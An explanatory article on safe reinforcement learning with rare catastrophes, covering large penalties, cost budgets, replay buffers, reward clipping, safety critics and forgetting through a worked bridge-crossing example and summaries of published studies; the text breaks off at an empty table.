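# Safe reinforcement learning with rare catastrophes: how large penalties and scarce failures shape what an agent learns

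## What does a reinforcement learning agent learn from, and what is special about a rare catastrophe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher rewards more likely, without being shown the right answer. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some of the actions an agent might try are unacceptable, such as flying a drone into a wall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that helped define the field, listed safe exploration among its problems and described it as arguably the most studied of them.

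Engineers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by programming a response to the danger in advance. The same agenda gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the learned behaviour whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent running a power grid could fail in far more ways than anyone can list, so it has to learn about at least some of the dangers from experience. But the worst events are usually also the rarest, so the agent has few examples to learn from.

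### States, actions and value estimates

At each step, the agent observes a state (such as a drone's position and speed), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Together, these four items are called a transition, and the agent learns everything from transitions. The policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead counts for 0.86.

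Many agents keep a value estimate, or Q-value, for each action in each state: a running guess at the total future reward that follows from taking that action there. Q-learning, the classic method of this type, corrects the guess after every transition:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, R the reward and s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a target that combines the reward just received with the highest estimated value available in the next state. The step size η sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one update. With η = 1, the target replaces the old estimate and discards what the agent had learned about that action in that state. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target.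 The estimates fit in a table when the problem is small, but large problems use a neural network instead, where correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with parameters θ that assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s. After an episode, the agent changes θ in proportion to G ∇log π(a|s), where G is the return that followed the action and the gradient ∇log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the action more probable. A positive return therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. Most implementations subtract a baseline from G, often a value estimate, so that the update depends on whether the action did better than expected. These agents normally learn only from episodes that their current policy produced.

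An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out that it had misjudged the others. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent ignores its estimates with a small probability ε and acts at random. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that this rule makes no attempt to avoid danger, since a random choice is as likely to land on the disastrous action as on any other. Q-learning with a table provably arrives at the correct values if the step sizes shrink in the right way and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. To meet the second condition, the agent would have to keep taking dangerous actions, and having accidents, forever.

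### The replay buffer

The simplest form of Q-learning uses each transition once and discards it. Most agents with neural networks instead store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. This lets the agent reuse its data and breaks up the long runs of near-identical situations that arise when a network trains on consecutive steps. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used a replay buffer to train a network on seven video games directly from the screen image. The buffer held the million most recent frames, and each update drew 32 transitions, with every stored transition equally likely to be chosen.

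The basic design has changed little. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) still describes the typical buffer as a first-in, first-out queue of fixed size, where new transitions overwrite the oldest. Under uniform sampling, how often a transition is replayed depends a good deal on chance. When Fujita simulated a buffer of 20 transitions with batches of 4, some transitions were sampled more than ten times before deletion and others were never sampled.

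For an ordinary transition this hardly matters, since thousands of similar ones sit beside it. A rare one has no such company. In the settings that became standard for Atari agents, which Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) took apart in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, the agent makes one update for every four actions and the buffer holds a million transitions. A transition therefore stays for 250,000 updates. With batches of 32 it comes up eight times on average, and then it is gone, whether it recorded a crash or an uneventful step down a corridor. Mnih and colleagues recognised the weakness themselves: their memory did not distinguish important transitions from the rest. (Prioritised replay, proposed in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), draws surprising transitions more often.)

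Replay also delays learning from new transitions. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, considered an agent that draws one transition per step from a full buffer of m transitions. The probability that it draws a given new transition within k steps (k ≤ m) is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. For k = 1,000, that is 63% with a buffer of 1,000 and about 0.1% with a buffer of a million. Real agents draw more than one transition at a time, which shortens the delay, but it still depends on buffer size. Zhang and Sutton add that when an important transition is delayed, so is its effect on the data the agent collects afterwards.

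That last point separates reinforcement learning from most other machine learning. A program that learns to classify photographs works through a fixed collection, which its mistakes do not change. In reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the training process influences which examples are generated. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left. Its data will come mostly from the left-hand side, and if its estimates change so that right looks better, its data will come mostly from the right. The agent's training distribution, the mix of transitions on which it trains, thus depends both on its behaviour and on how it samples the buffer. A large buffer smooths these switches because it averages over many past policies, but it cannot supply transitions that none of those policies produced.

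### A bridge that rarely collapses

The most direct way to signal danger to an agent is with a negative reward. A transition is catastrophic if it takes the agent into a state it should never or almost never enter. Such a transition earns the reward −r, where r is the penalty. The reward scheme is asymmetric when r is far larger than any reward for an ordinary success.

Suppose an agent has to cross a river. A detour always pays 0.8. A bridge is quicker and pays 1, but on any crossing it collapses with a hazard probability p of 0.001, and then it pays −r. The whole task is a single choice, so no future values enter into it and the Q-learning update reduces to Q ← Q + η(R − Q). The true value of the bridge is

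0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × r = 0.999 − 0.001r

With a penalty of r = 1,000, the bridge is worth −0.001 and the agent should take the detour, which is worth 0.8. With r = 100, the bridge is worth 0.899 and the agent should cross it. The two options are equally good when 0.999 − 0.001r = 0.8, which gives r = 199. For a hazard probability p, the break-even penalty is 0.2/p − 1.

So whether an agent should avoid the bridge depends on both r and p. If the bridge collapses once in 1,000 crossings, the agent should cross when r = 100 but take the detour when r = 1,000. If r stays at 100 but the bridge collapses twice as often, the value of crossing drops to 0.798, and the detour becomes slightly better. The agent therefore has to tell a hazard of 1 in 1,000 from a hazard of 1 in 500 using only its own crossings.

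The rewards used in training must also reflect the size of the penalty. Mnih and colleagues worked with games whose scores ran on very different scales, so they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They acknowledged that their agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In the river example, this rule makes the detour worth 1 and the bridge worth 0.998. These values don't depend on r, so the agent would take the detour both at r = 1,000, where it is the right choice, and at r = 100, where it is the wrong one.

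Choosing r is difficult even without such a rule. Bista (2026), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward that way, or if its value estimates are poor in situations it has rarely seen. A designer can raise r, but a larger penalty also makes the learning signal noisier. The choice is also hard because r both represents how bad a collapse is and determines how often the agent will risk one.

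### Costs and budgets

A constrained Markov decision process separates the two. Alongside the reward, each transition carries a cost, for instance 1 for a collapse and 0 for anything else. Write J(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π, and C(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs. The designer sets a cost budget d, and the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

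The designer now states how many violations are tolerable, and the algorithm determines how heavily to weigh safety against reward. The agent usually learns a second value estimate, called a cost critic, which predicts future costs as the ordinary estimate predicts future rewards. Some methods instead train a safety critic, which predicts the probability of staying safe.

Most algorithms enforce the budget with a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

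min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The policy tries to make this expression large while the multiplier tries to make it small. In practice the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + η′(C(π) − d))

where η′ is a step size of its own. When the agent overspends its budget, λ rises, and when it underspends, λ falls. For any given λ the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is R − λc, with c the cost of the transition. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this substitution as a common way to reuse standard methods, and notes that the procedure reaches the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. A budget is therefore less different from a penalty than it first appears. The multiplier is a penalty that the algorithm sets for itself.

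The two coincide in the bridge example. Suppose a collapse gives a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.0005, or one collapse in 2,000 choices. For a given λ, the value of crossing is 0.999 − 0.001λ, the earlier formula with λ in place of r, so the agent switches to the detour at λ = 199. When λ is below 199, the agent always crosses, its expected cost is twice the budget, and λ rises. When λ is above 199, the agent always takes the detour, its cost is zero, and λ falls. The best policy within the budget is to cross half the time, for an average reward of 0.8995, but an agent that always picks the higher-valued action cannot follow that policy and instead alternates between always crossing and always taking the detour.

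Full-sized problems show the same swings. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simulated robot with the standard update and saw the cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. They attributed this to the update, which only accumulates past violations. Adding two terms from industrial control, one that responds to the current violation and another that responds to its trend, damped the swings considerably. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the oscillation further, tested so far in simulation.

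A budget also limits only an average, so a policy can respect it and still collapse the bridge tomorrow. The limit doesn't hold during learning either. Stooke and colleagues observe that the convergence proofs rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

### Learning from events that seldom happen

An agent learns nothing about the bridge from a penalty or a budget until the bridge collapses. An agent that crosses 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no collapse. If it sees none, its value estimate for the bridge approaches 1 whether the penalty is 100 or a million, because it has never received the penalty. A multiplier does no better on the same data, because the measured cost is zero and λ falls, even though the true cost of always crossing is double the budget.

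A single collapse can reverse the agent's preference. Suppose an agent with η = 0.1 values the bridge at 1 and the detour at 0.8, and the bridge collapses once at r = 100. The temporal-difference error is −101, and the bridge's estimated value drops to −9.1. The agent now values the detour far more than the bridge, although the bridge is still the right choice at this penalty. If the agent explores with ε = 0.1, picking either route with equal chance when it acts at random, the share of trips on which it takes the bridge falls from 95% to 5%. It then gathers bridge data at about a nineteenth of the former rate, just when its estimate is least accurate.

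This leaves three questions. How does a large penalty affect the data that the agent collects and trains on? How do those data affect its behaviour when they contain too few failures, or one failure that outweighs everything else? And how can a designer change the data, whether by exposing the agent to danger more carefully, keeping records of past failures, or producing failures on purpose?

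## How do large penalties for rare events change the data an agent learns from?

A penalty has to outweigh whatever an agent can gain by taking a risk, so the rarer an accident is, the larger its penalty must be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked this out for a car that learns to overtake. A drive earns −r if there is an accident, and otherwise a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the overtake smoothly or stays stuck in its lane. If a policy has accidents on a fraction p of its drives, they add −pr to its expected return.

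When the accident probability p times the penalty r is close to zero, accidents hardly affect the comparison between policies. A reckless policy that completes more overtakes can then score higher than a defensive one that sometimes gives up, and training will favour it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that r must be much larger than 1/p. Recklessness can gain the car at most 2, the difference between the best and worst ordinary returns, so a crash probability of p is never worth accepting once r exceeds about 2/p. For a target of one accident in a billion drives, the penalty has to be in the billions, on a scale where a perfect overtake earns 1.

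The same rule applies to the bridge, where less is at stake. If the bridge collapsed once in a million crossings instead of once in 1,000, its break-even penalty would rise from 199 to 199,999.

### The cost of a noisy return

A designer who knew p could set the penalty and stop there. The agent has to estimate the value of its actions from sampled returns, and a large, rare penalty makes those returns very noisy. The usual measure of noise is the variance, which is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents contribute pr² to the first term. The second term is at most (pr + 1 − p)², because every other return lies between −1 and 1. Writing G for the return, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues obtain

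Var[G] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

The approximation holds when p is small and r is well above 1/p. In that range the variance is larger than the penalty itself.

For the bridge, the exact variance is p(1 − p)(1 + r)², which is about 1,001 when r = 1,000. The standard error of an average over n crossings is √(variance/n), so the agent needs about 100,000 crossings, including about 100 collapses, to estimate the bridge's value with a standard error of 0.1. When r = 100, the variance is about 10 and roughly 1,000 crossings are enough. Raising the penalty tenfold therefore requires about a hundred times as many crossings, even though the probability of collapse is unchanged.

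The agent needs less precision at r = 1,000, since the bridge and the detour then differ by 0.8. Reaching a standard error of 0.4 takes about 6,300 crossings, so the bridge still collapses six times on average while the agent learns that the detour is better.

The agent needs more data as accidents become rarer. If the penalty r rises in proportion to 1/p, where p is the accident probability, the variance also rises in proportion to 1/p, and the agent needs about 100 accidents for a standard error of 0.1, however rare they are. At one accident in a billion drives, that takes 100 billion drives, and even the first accident takes a billion on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat 1/p episodes as a lower bound for any algorithm that learns by maximising the expected return.

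Real agents update on small batches, and no single batch has an average return near the true value of −0.001. A batch of 32 crossings averages 1 if there is no collapse and about −30 if there is one.

Subtracting a baseline, the standard way to reduce the variance of a policy gradient, does not help much here. The best possible baseline for crossing the bridge is its true value of −0.001, and subtracting that still leaves returns of about 1 and −1,000. An agent would also have to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out.

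### Taking safety out of the learned part

They responded by splitting the driving policy into two parts, so that the learned part no longer has to prevent accidents. The learned part chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position in the lane, and, for each nearby car, whether to give way, go first or keep a distance. A conventional planner then searches for the path that best fits these desires and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another car. Since the planner handles collisions, the reward no longer needs an enormous penalty, and the learned part can be trained for comfort and for negotiating with other drivers.

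They demonstrated the design on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some have to swap sides in heavy traffic. They used a proprietary simulator, planner and data, and call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The planner's protection also depends on its predictions of where the other cars will go.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) directly compares penalties with hard constraints by training agents on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle follows a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, although the lane ends at 1.8 metres. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop whose top is above a ceiling it must not cross. Two of the agents received a penalty for every step outside the safe region, one a penalty of 1 and the other a penalty of 1,000. A third used a multiplier with a cost budget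 of zero. The paper's own method adds a layer that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one from which a backup controller can still return the vehicle to safety. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
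| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constraint layer | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The large penalty kept the vehicles safe, or nearly so, but in the lane task it doubled the tracking error because the agent stayed further from the edge than it had to. The constraint layer avoided this extra error, but it requires a model of how the vehicle moves.

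These tasks provide little evidence about rare hazards, however. The path leads out of the safe region on every run, so an untrained agent collects plenty of violations. The simulated vehicles are also deterministic, so an action in a given state is either always safe or always unsafe. An agent can learn from a penalty of 1,000 much more easily under those conditions than on a bridge that fails once in 1,000 crossings.

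### What clipping does to a large penalty

Engineers often limit extreme rewards by clipping them. The rule that Mnih and colleagues used for Atari games replaces every reward with its sign, so it gave the bridge a value of 0.998 however large the penalty. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain that a clipped agent maximises how often it receives rewards instead of their sum. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are worth far more than pellets, but their clipped agent received the same reward for either.

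Clipping also prevents a designer from setting a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain from a catastrophe. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the highest return the agent could earn in an episode, so that no catastrophe could be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, their agent used clipped rewards, so the penalty could not exceed 1, and a catastrophe that led to a few extra points still increased the agent's total reward.

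Clipping can also exaggerate small penalties relative to large rewards. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced an exploration method for difficult games, ran into this problem with Pitfall, where small penalties are common and rewards of 2,000 to 5,000 are rare. Clipping made avoiding the small penalties so important that learning the game became nearly impossible. Multiplying every reward by 0.001 instead preserved their relative sizes, and the agent learned.

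The early Atari agents clipped the temporal-difference error as well, and on the bridge this has the opposite effect to clipping the reward. Suppose the agent receives the true rewards but limits every error to between −1 and 1. A collapse then lowers the estimate by at most η, the step size, however large r is. The estimate settles where the small upward steps after safe crossings balance the occasional full step down:

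0.999 × (1 − Q) = 0.001 × 1, so Q ≈ 0.999

The estimate for the detour settles at its true value of 0.8, so the agent crosses the bridge whatever the penalty, whereas with clipped rewards it always takes the detour. The Huber loss, often used to train value networks, limits the influence of large errors in the same way as error clipping.

Engineers accept such distortions because a neural network may otherwise be very hard to train. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to output numbers between 0 and 1,023, but made every thousandth target 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent worked best with a very small step size, about 0.0003, which limited the damage from the rare large targets but meant the network barely improved at predicting the ordinary numbers.

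Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales the targets using a running mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the network's last layer so that the rescaling does not change its predictions. It allowed a step size ten times larger and learned much faster. On 32 of 57 Atari games, an agent with Pop-Art and no clipping did at least as well as the agent with clipping.

Rescaling keeps rewards in proportion, so a large penalty remains large relative to the other rewards, and the noise remains too. On the bridge with r = 1,000, rescaling changes the reward for a collapse to −31.6 and for a safe crossing to 0.03, and shrinks the gap between bridge and detour to 0.025. Damaging updates to the network become less likely, but the agent needs as many collapses as before to learn which route is better.

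Clipping is a sensible choice in tasks where the extreme samples matter little. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) studied robots that had to reach a target position and hold it. Capping the part of the reward that penalised high speeds restored much of the performance in settings where the uncapped reward had failed. The paper's explanation is that a few high-speed samples had been dominating the value estimates, which the agent fits by squared error. Understating the penalty for a brief burst of speed does little harm, but capping the penalty for a collapse would hide how bad a collapse is, which is what the agent most needs to learn about the bridge.

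### Which transitions carry the information?

Most of what an agent collects near a rare hazard is uneventful. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that such data contain very little information about the events that matter, and they give the problem a mathematical form. Let Y be the gradient that a learner computes from a single sample, and let ρ be the fraction of samples that are safety-critical. The expected gradient splits into two parts:

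E[Y] = E[Y · 1(ordinary)] + E[Y · 1(critical)]

Here 1(·) equals 1 for samples of the named kind and 0 for the rest. Liu and Feng assume that the ordinary part is zero. The gradients from ordinary samples then average to zero and only add noise to each update. A learner that sets these gradients to zero gets the same expected update with less variance. If the size of a gradient is also unrelated to whether the sample is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million when one sample in a million is critical.

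Under the same assumptions, the number of samples needed for a given relative precision grows with 1/ρ² if the learner uses every sample, and with 1/ρ if it uses only the critical ones. Discarding the ordinary samples therefore greatly reduces the number needed, but it doesn't make critical samples more frequent, so the learner still has to wait for the rare events to occur.

The bridge example shows when it is safe to assume that the ordinary part is zero. A policy gradient agent crosses half the time, and a single parameter sets its probability of crossing through a logistic function. The slope of its expected return with respect to that parameter is 0.25 × (value of the bridge − value of the detour). Safe crossings and detours together contribute 0.25 × (0.999 − 0.8), or about 0.05. Collapses contribute −0.25 × 0.001r, which is −0.25 at r = 1,000, about five times the size of the ordinary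 part, and −0.025 at r = 100, about half its size.

So the ordinary samples have a nonzero average, which contains the whole advantage of the bridge over the detour. At r = 1,000, leaving them out changes the gradient from −0.20 to −0.25, and the agent still correctly learns to take the detour. At r = 100, leaving them out changes the gradient from +0.025 to −0.025, and the agent learns to avoid the bridge when it should cross it.

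The other assumption also fails when the penalty is large. At r = 1,000, collapses account for 99.8% of the average squared gradient, so almost all of the noise comes from whether a batch contains a collapse. Removing the ordinary samples therefore cuts the variance by only about 0.2%. Under the assumption, the variance would have fallen by a factor of at least 2,000, because the agent crosses half the time and one sample in 2,000 is a collapse.

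Liu and Feng say they make both assumptions to simplify the theory, and that the ordinary part only has to be much smaller than the critical part. Their main example is safety testing, where a model learns to steer the surrounding traffic to provoke mistakes by the car under test. This example meets the condition because the model can't learn how to provoke mistakes from uneventful traffic. Their own method for this task, dense reinforcement learning, trains only on the critical moments. The condition also suits an objective that counts only accidents, but not an agent that has to weigh a danger against a benefit, unless the danger is much larger.

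Critical samples also include near misses, in which the car got into danger and escaped. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper, warn that training on crashes alone may not work, because the learner needs to compare crashes with near misses to learn which action made the difference. Much of a recording that ends in a crash can also be irrelevant, since the car may have been driving normally until the last few seconds.

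The most informative transitions may not involve danger. Huang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams*, simulated teams of drones in two hazardous settings and looked for "key experiences", the small set of transitions that steer learning. In a chemical leak, the drones soon learned to reach their destination, and the key experiences were then mostly corrections that separated a safe, efficient approach from a poor one. In a wildfire, successful interceptions were rare for most of training, so the key experiences were mostly successes and near successes.

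In both the leak and fire tasks, training runs tended to do better when key experiences were over-represented among the transitions with large temporal-difference errors. The rank correlation between this over-representation and the final success rate was 0.37 for the leak and 0.70 for the fire. These are correlations across different training settings, and the researchers identified the key experiences afterwards, using criteria specific to each task. An agent doesn't have these labels during training, and a large error is only a rough guide to which experiences are key, since it can also come from chance or an unstable estimate.

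### Caution removes the data about the hazard

Liu and Feng note that as a system becomes safer, critical events become rarer, which makes further improvement harder. Saunders and colleagues measured this effect in Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched the agent play, blocked each catastrophic move before it took effect, and penalized the agent for trying. A classifier trained on the person's recorded decisions then took over the blocking.

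The time the person had to spend is the product of the seconds per observation, the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needed. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or a little over four hours in total.

The middle number was low only because the agent was early in its training and kept trying the forbidden move. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and the ratio rose to around 100,000 observations for each catastrophic one. If the person had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues conclude that human oversight can take longer when an agent learns faster, because the agent stops producing examples of catastrophes sooner. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early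 on, while someone is there to block them.

In the bridge example, the same change affects the agent's own training. While the agent crosses at every step, a batch of 32 transitions contains 0.032 collapses on average, or about one collapse every 31 batches. If the agent starts avoiding the bridge after a run of bad luck and explores with ε = 0.05, it picks the bridge by chance on 2.5% of steps, and a collapse appears on average once every 1,250 batches.

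The replay buffer delays the change but does not prevent it. A buffer of a million transitions holds about 1,000 collapses while the agent always crosses, but only about 25 a million steps after the switch. The agent's estimate of the hazard probability from the buffer is typically off by about 3% with 1,000 collapses and by 20% with 25.

This loss of data does harm if the agent has misjudged the danger or the bridge changes, because the agent now collects the evidence needed to correct its estimate only a fortieth as often. It also does harm if something else depends on the same data, as the classifier in Pong does.

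### Failures that end the episode

A catastrophe can also reduce data more directly, by ending the episode. In the study by Huang and colleagues, drones move through an environment where each location, or each combination of location and speed, has its own probability of destroying them. The drones are not given these probabilities in advance, and a destroyed drone collects no more data. In a real mission the drone would be lost permanently, so the number of drones a team can lose limits how much experience it can gather, even if it adds more computers to process the data.

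Ending episodes early also changes which states the agent learns about. If an agent has a 1% chance of crashing at every step, it reaches step 100 in 37% of its episodes and step 500 in fewer than 1%, so its buffer fills mostly with data from the early stages of the task. It can't gather much data about later dangers until it has learned to survive the earlier ones.

Saunders and colleagues noticed this limit when they considered other games. All the catastrophes in their experiments could happen at the start of play. But in Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms, an agent might take 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would have to watch for at least a year to see them all.

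### Safety critics and scarce failures

A separate estimate of danger also has few failures to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground while being pushed. A safety critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. It is trained on recorded runs, where a state is labelled unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps and safe otherwise. Each fall therefore yields up to H unsafe examples instead of one, which helps to offset the shortage, but the critic gives less weight to states long before the fall because their connection to it is less certain.

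Falls become scarce again as the robot improves. Ju and colleagues explain that the training data then drift towards safe states, and the critic may fit only the current stage of training and stop recognising earlier kinds of failure. They store failures in a separate buffer to prevent this. Measuring the critic's accuracy does not reveal the problem. In the bridge example, a critic that always predicts safety is right 99.9% of the time when the agent crosses at every step, and 99.9975% of the time once it crosses on 2.5% of steps.

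According to Liu and Feng, ordinary examples can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one in the perception systems of self-driving cars, but the usual methods for rebalancing data handle ratios of only up to about a thousand to one.

A critic can also lack examples of the actions it will have to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) considers a safety filter, which checks each action a robot proposes and changes it if it looks dangerous. Engineers commonly train such a filter's critic on data from a policy whose only aim is to stay safe. When the robot has to handle a bag, that policy may never grasp it. The critic then learns how well a robot can stay safe by leaving the bag alone, but it has few examples of a robot dragging the bag along the table, which is the kind of action the filter has to evaluate in use.

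Hard constraints are the extreme case of this effect. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues, the constraint layer corrected every action before the drone carried it out, so the replay buffer contained only corrected actions. The policy was never exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes during training, and it came to depend completely on the layer. When the researchers removed the layer after training, none of the drone's test flights were safe.

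## Why do agents return to mistakes they were punished for?

A large penalty usually stops an agent from repeating a mistake for a while, but the effect often wears off, for two separate reasons. First, a value estimate is a kind of running average, so a series of safe outcomes can outweigh an old penalty, even when the agent keeps its estimates in a simple table. Second, in a neural network, the penalty's effect can fade without any new experience of the danger, because training on other situations changes the same weights.

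### How safe crossings wash out a penalty

Take the bridge with a penalty of r = 1,000, where the agent should use the detour. Suppose an agent with a step size of η = 0.1 has crossed safely many times and values the bridge at 1. Then the bridge collapses, and the estimate drops to

1 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 1) = −99.1

Each safe crossing after that shrinks the gap between the estimate and 1 by a tenth, so after n safe crossings the gap is 100.1 × 0.9ⁿ. At n = 59 the estimate rises above 0.8, the value of the detour, and the agent prefers the bridge again, although the bridge is as dangerous as before.

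With ε = 0.05, an agent that prefers the detour crosses the bridge on only 2.5% of steps, so the 59 crossings take about 2,360 steps. The agent then crosses on nearly every step until the next collapse, which comes after 1,000 crossings on average. Over a long run, the bridge collapses about once every 3,300 steps. If the agent always preferred the detour and crossed only to explore, the bridge would collapse once every 40,000 steps.

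A bigger penalty barely delays the agent's return, because the number of safe crossings needed grows with the logarithm of r. Each tenfold increase in r adds only about 22 crossings. With a penalty of a million, the agent returns to the bridge after 125 safe crossings.

The cause is the constant step size. A reward from k crossings ago has a weight of η(1 − η)ᵏ in the current estimate. With η = 0.1, the estimate mostly reflects about the last ten crossings, while collapses are about 1,000 crossings apart. If the agent crossed on every step, its estimate would average the bridge's true value, −0.001, over the long run, but it would be above 0.8 about 94% of the time and far too low the rest of the time.

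A step size that shrinks with the number of crossings avoids this. If the agent uses η = 1/n on its nth crossing, its estimate is the plain average of all its rewards from the bridge. With one collapse in N crossings, that average is 1 − 1,001/N, which doesn't rise above 0.8 until N passes 5,005. The bridge would collapse about five times on average in that many crossings, so the estimate will probably stay low. With a penalty ten times larger, the average after one collapse would take about ten times as many crossings to rise above 0.8.

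*Learning to Act*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the general conditions for an estimate to converge to the average. The step sizes must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number. A constant step size fails the second condition. A shrinking step size, however, makes the agent slow to adapt if the bridge changes. After 100,000 crossings of a sound bridge, a plain average would hardly change at the first signs of decay.

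The agent should also count its tries of each action separately. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025), which proves finite-time guarantees for a form of Q-learning, divides the step size by the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. If the agent counted all its steps together, thousands of trips by the detour would shrink the step size for the bridge too, and the agent would learn very little from its next few crossings.

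A constant step size can work if it is well below the hazard probability, but the agent then learns more slowly. With η = 0.0001, the estimate reflects roughly the last 10,000 crossings, which include about ten collapses.

### How a neural network loses a hazard

In a table, the estimate for the bridge changes only when the agent crosses it. If the agent stopped exploring after the collapse, the estimate would stay at −99.1 indefinitely. A neural network's estimates share weights, so training only on other situations can move the estimate for the bridge up or down. This drift, called catastrophic forgetting, goes uncorrected because the data contain no new collapses.

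In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first released in 2016, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue that agents keep returning to known disasters because large penalties stop working once the replay buffer has overwritten the failures. Keeping all past data only postpones the problem, since states that the policy no longer visits become an ever smaller share of the training data. If an agent recorded 1,000 collapses in its first million steps and none in the next 99 million, collapses would make up one in 100,000 of its transitions even in an unlimited buffer.

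Adventure Seeker is a simple task designed to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the new height. Falling off either end is the catastrophe and ends the episode. The solution is to move right when below a certain position and left when above it.

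Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, the type of agent Mnih and colleagues had used for Atari games, with one hidden layer of 128 units. It soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began to move right from every position and fell off again. They attribute this to the shape of the reward. The agent probably relapses because, once it stops falling, it collects data in which higher ground always gives more reward, and the network extends this pattern to the edge.

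The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the network ended up dropping it at a constant rate.

These relapses are less surprising given how quickly the agents' policies change. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) connects forgetting to "policy churn", an earlier finding that a few updates can change an agent's preferred action in a large share of states. Most of those changes are harmless, but a change near the edge of the hill can be fatal.

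### Testing whether learning is the cause

Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation in Pong. Their agent had mastered the game while the classifier blocked the forbidden move towards the bottom of the screen, yet it still attempted that move about once in 100 episodes. The agent may have occasionally picked an unlikely action because it sampled its actions from a probability distribution, or continued training may have been changing its policy. To separate these causes, they tested the agent with learning switched off, with the most probable action always chosen, and with both changes together.

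| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
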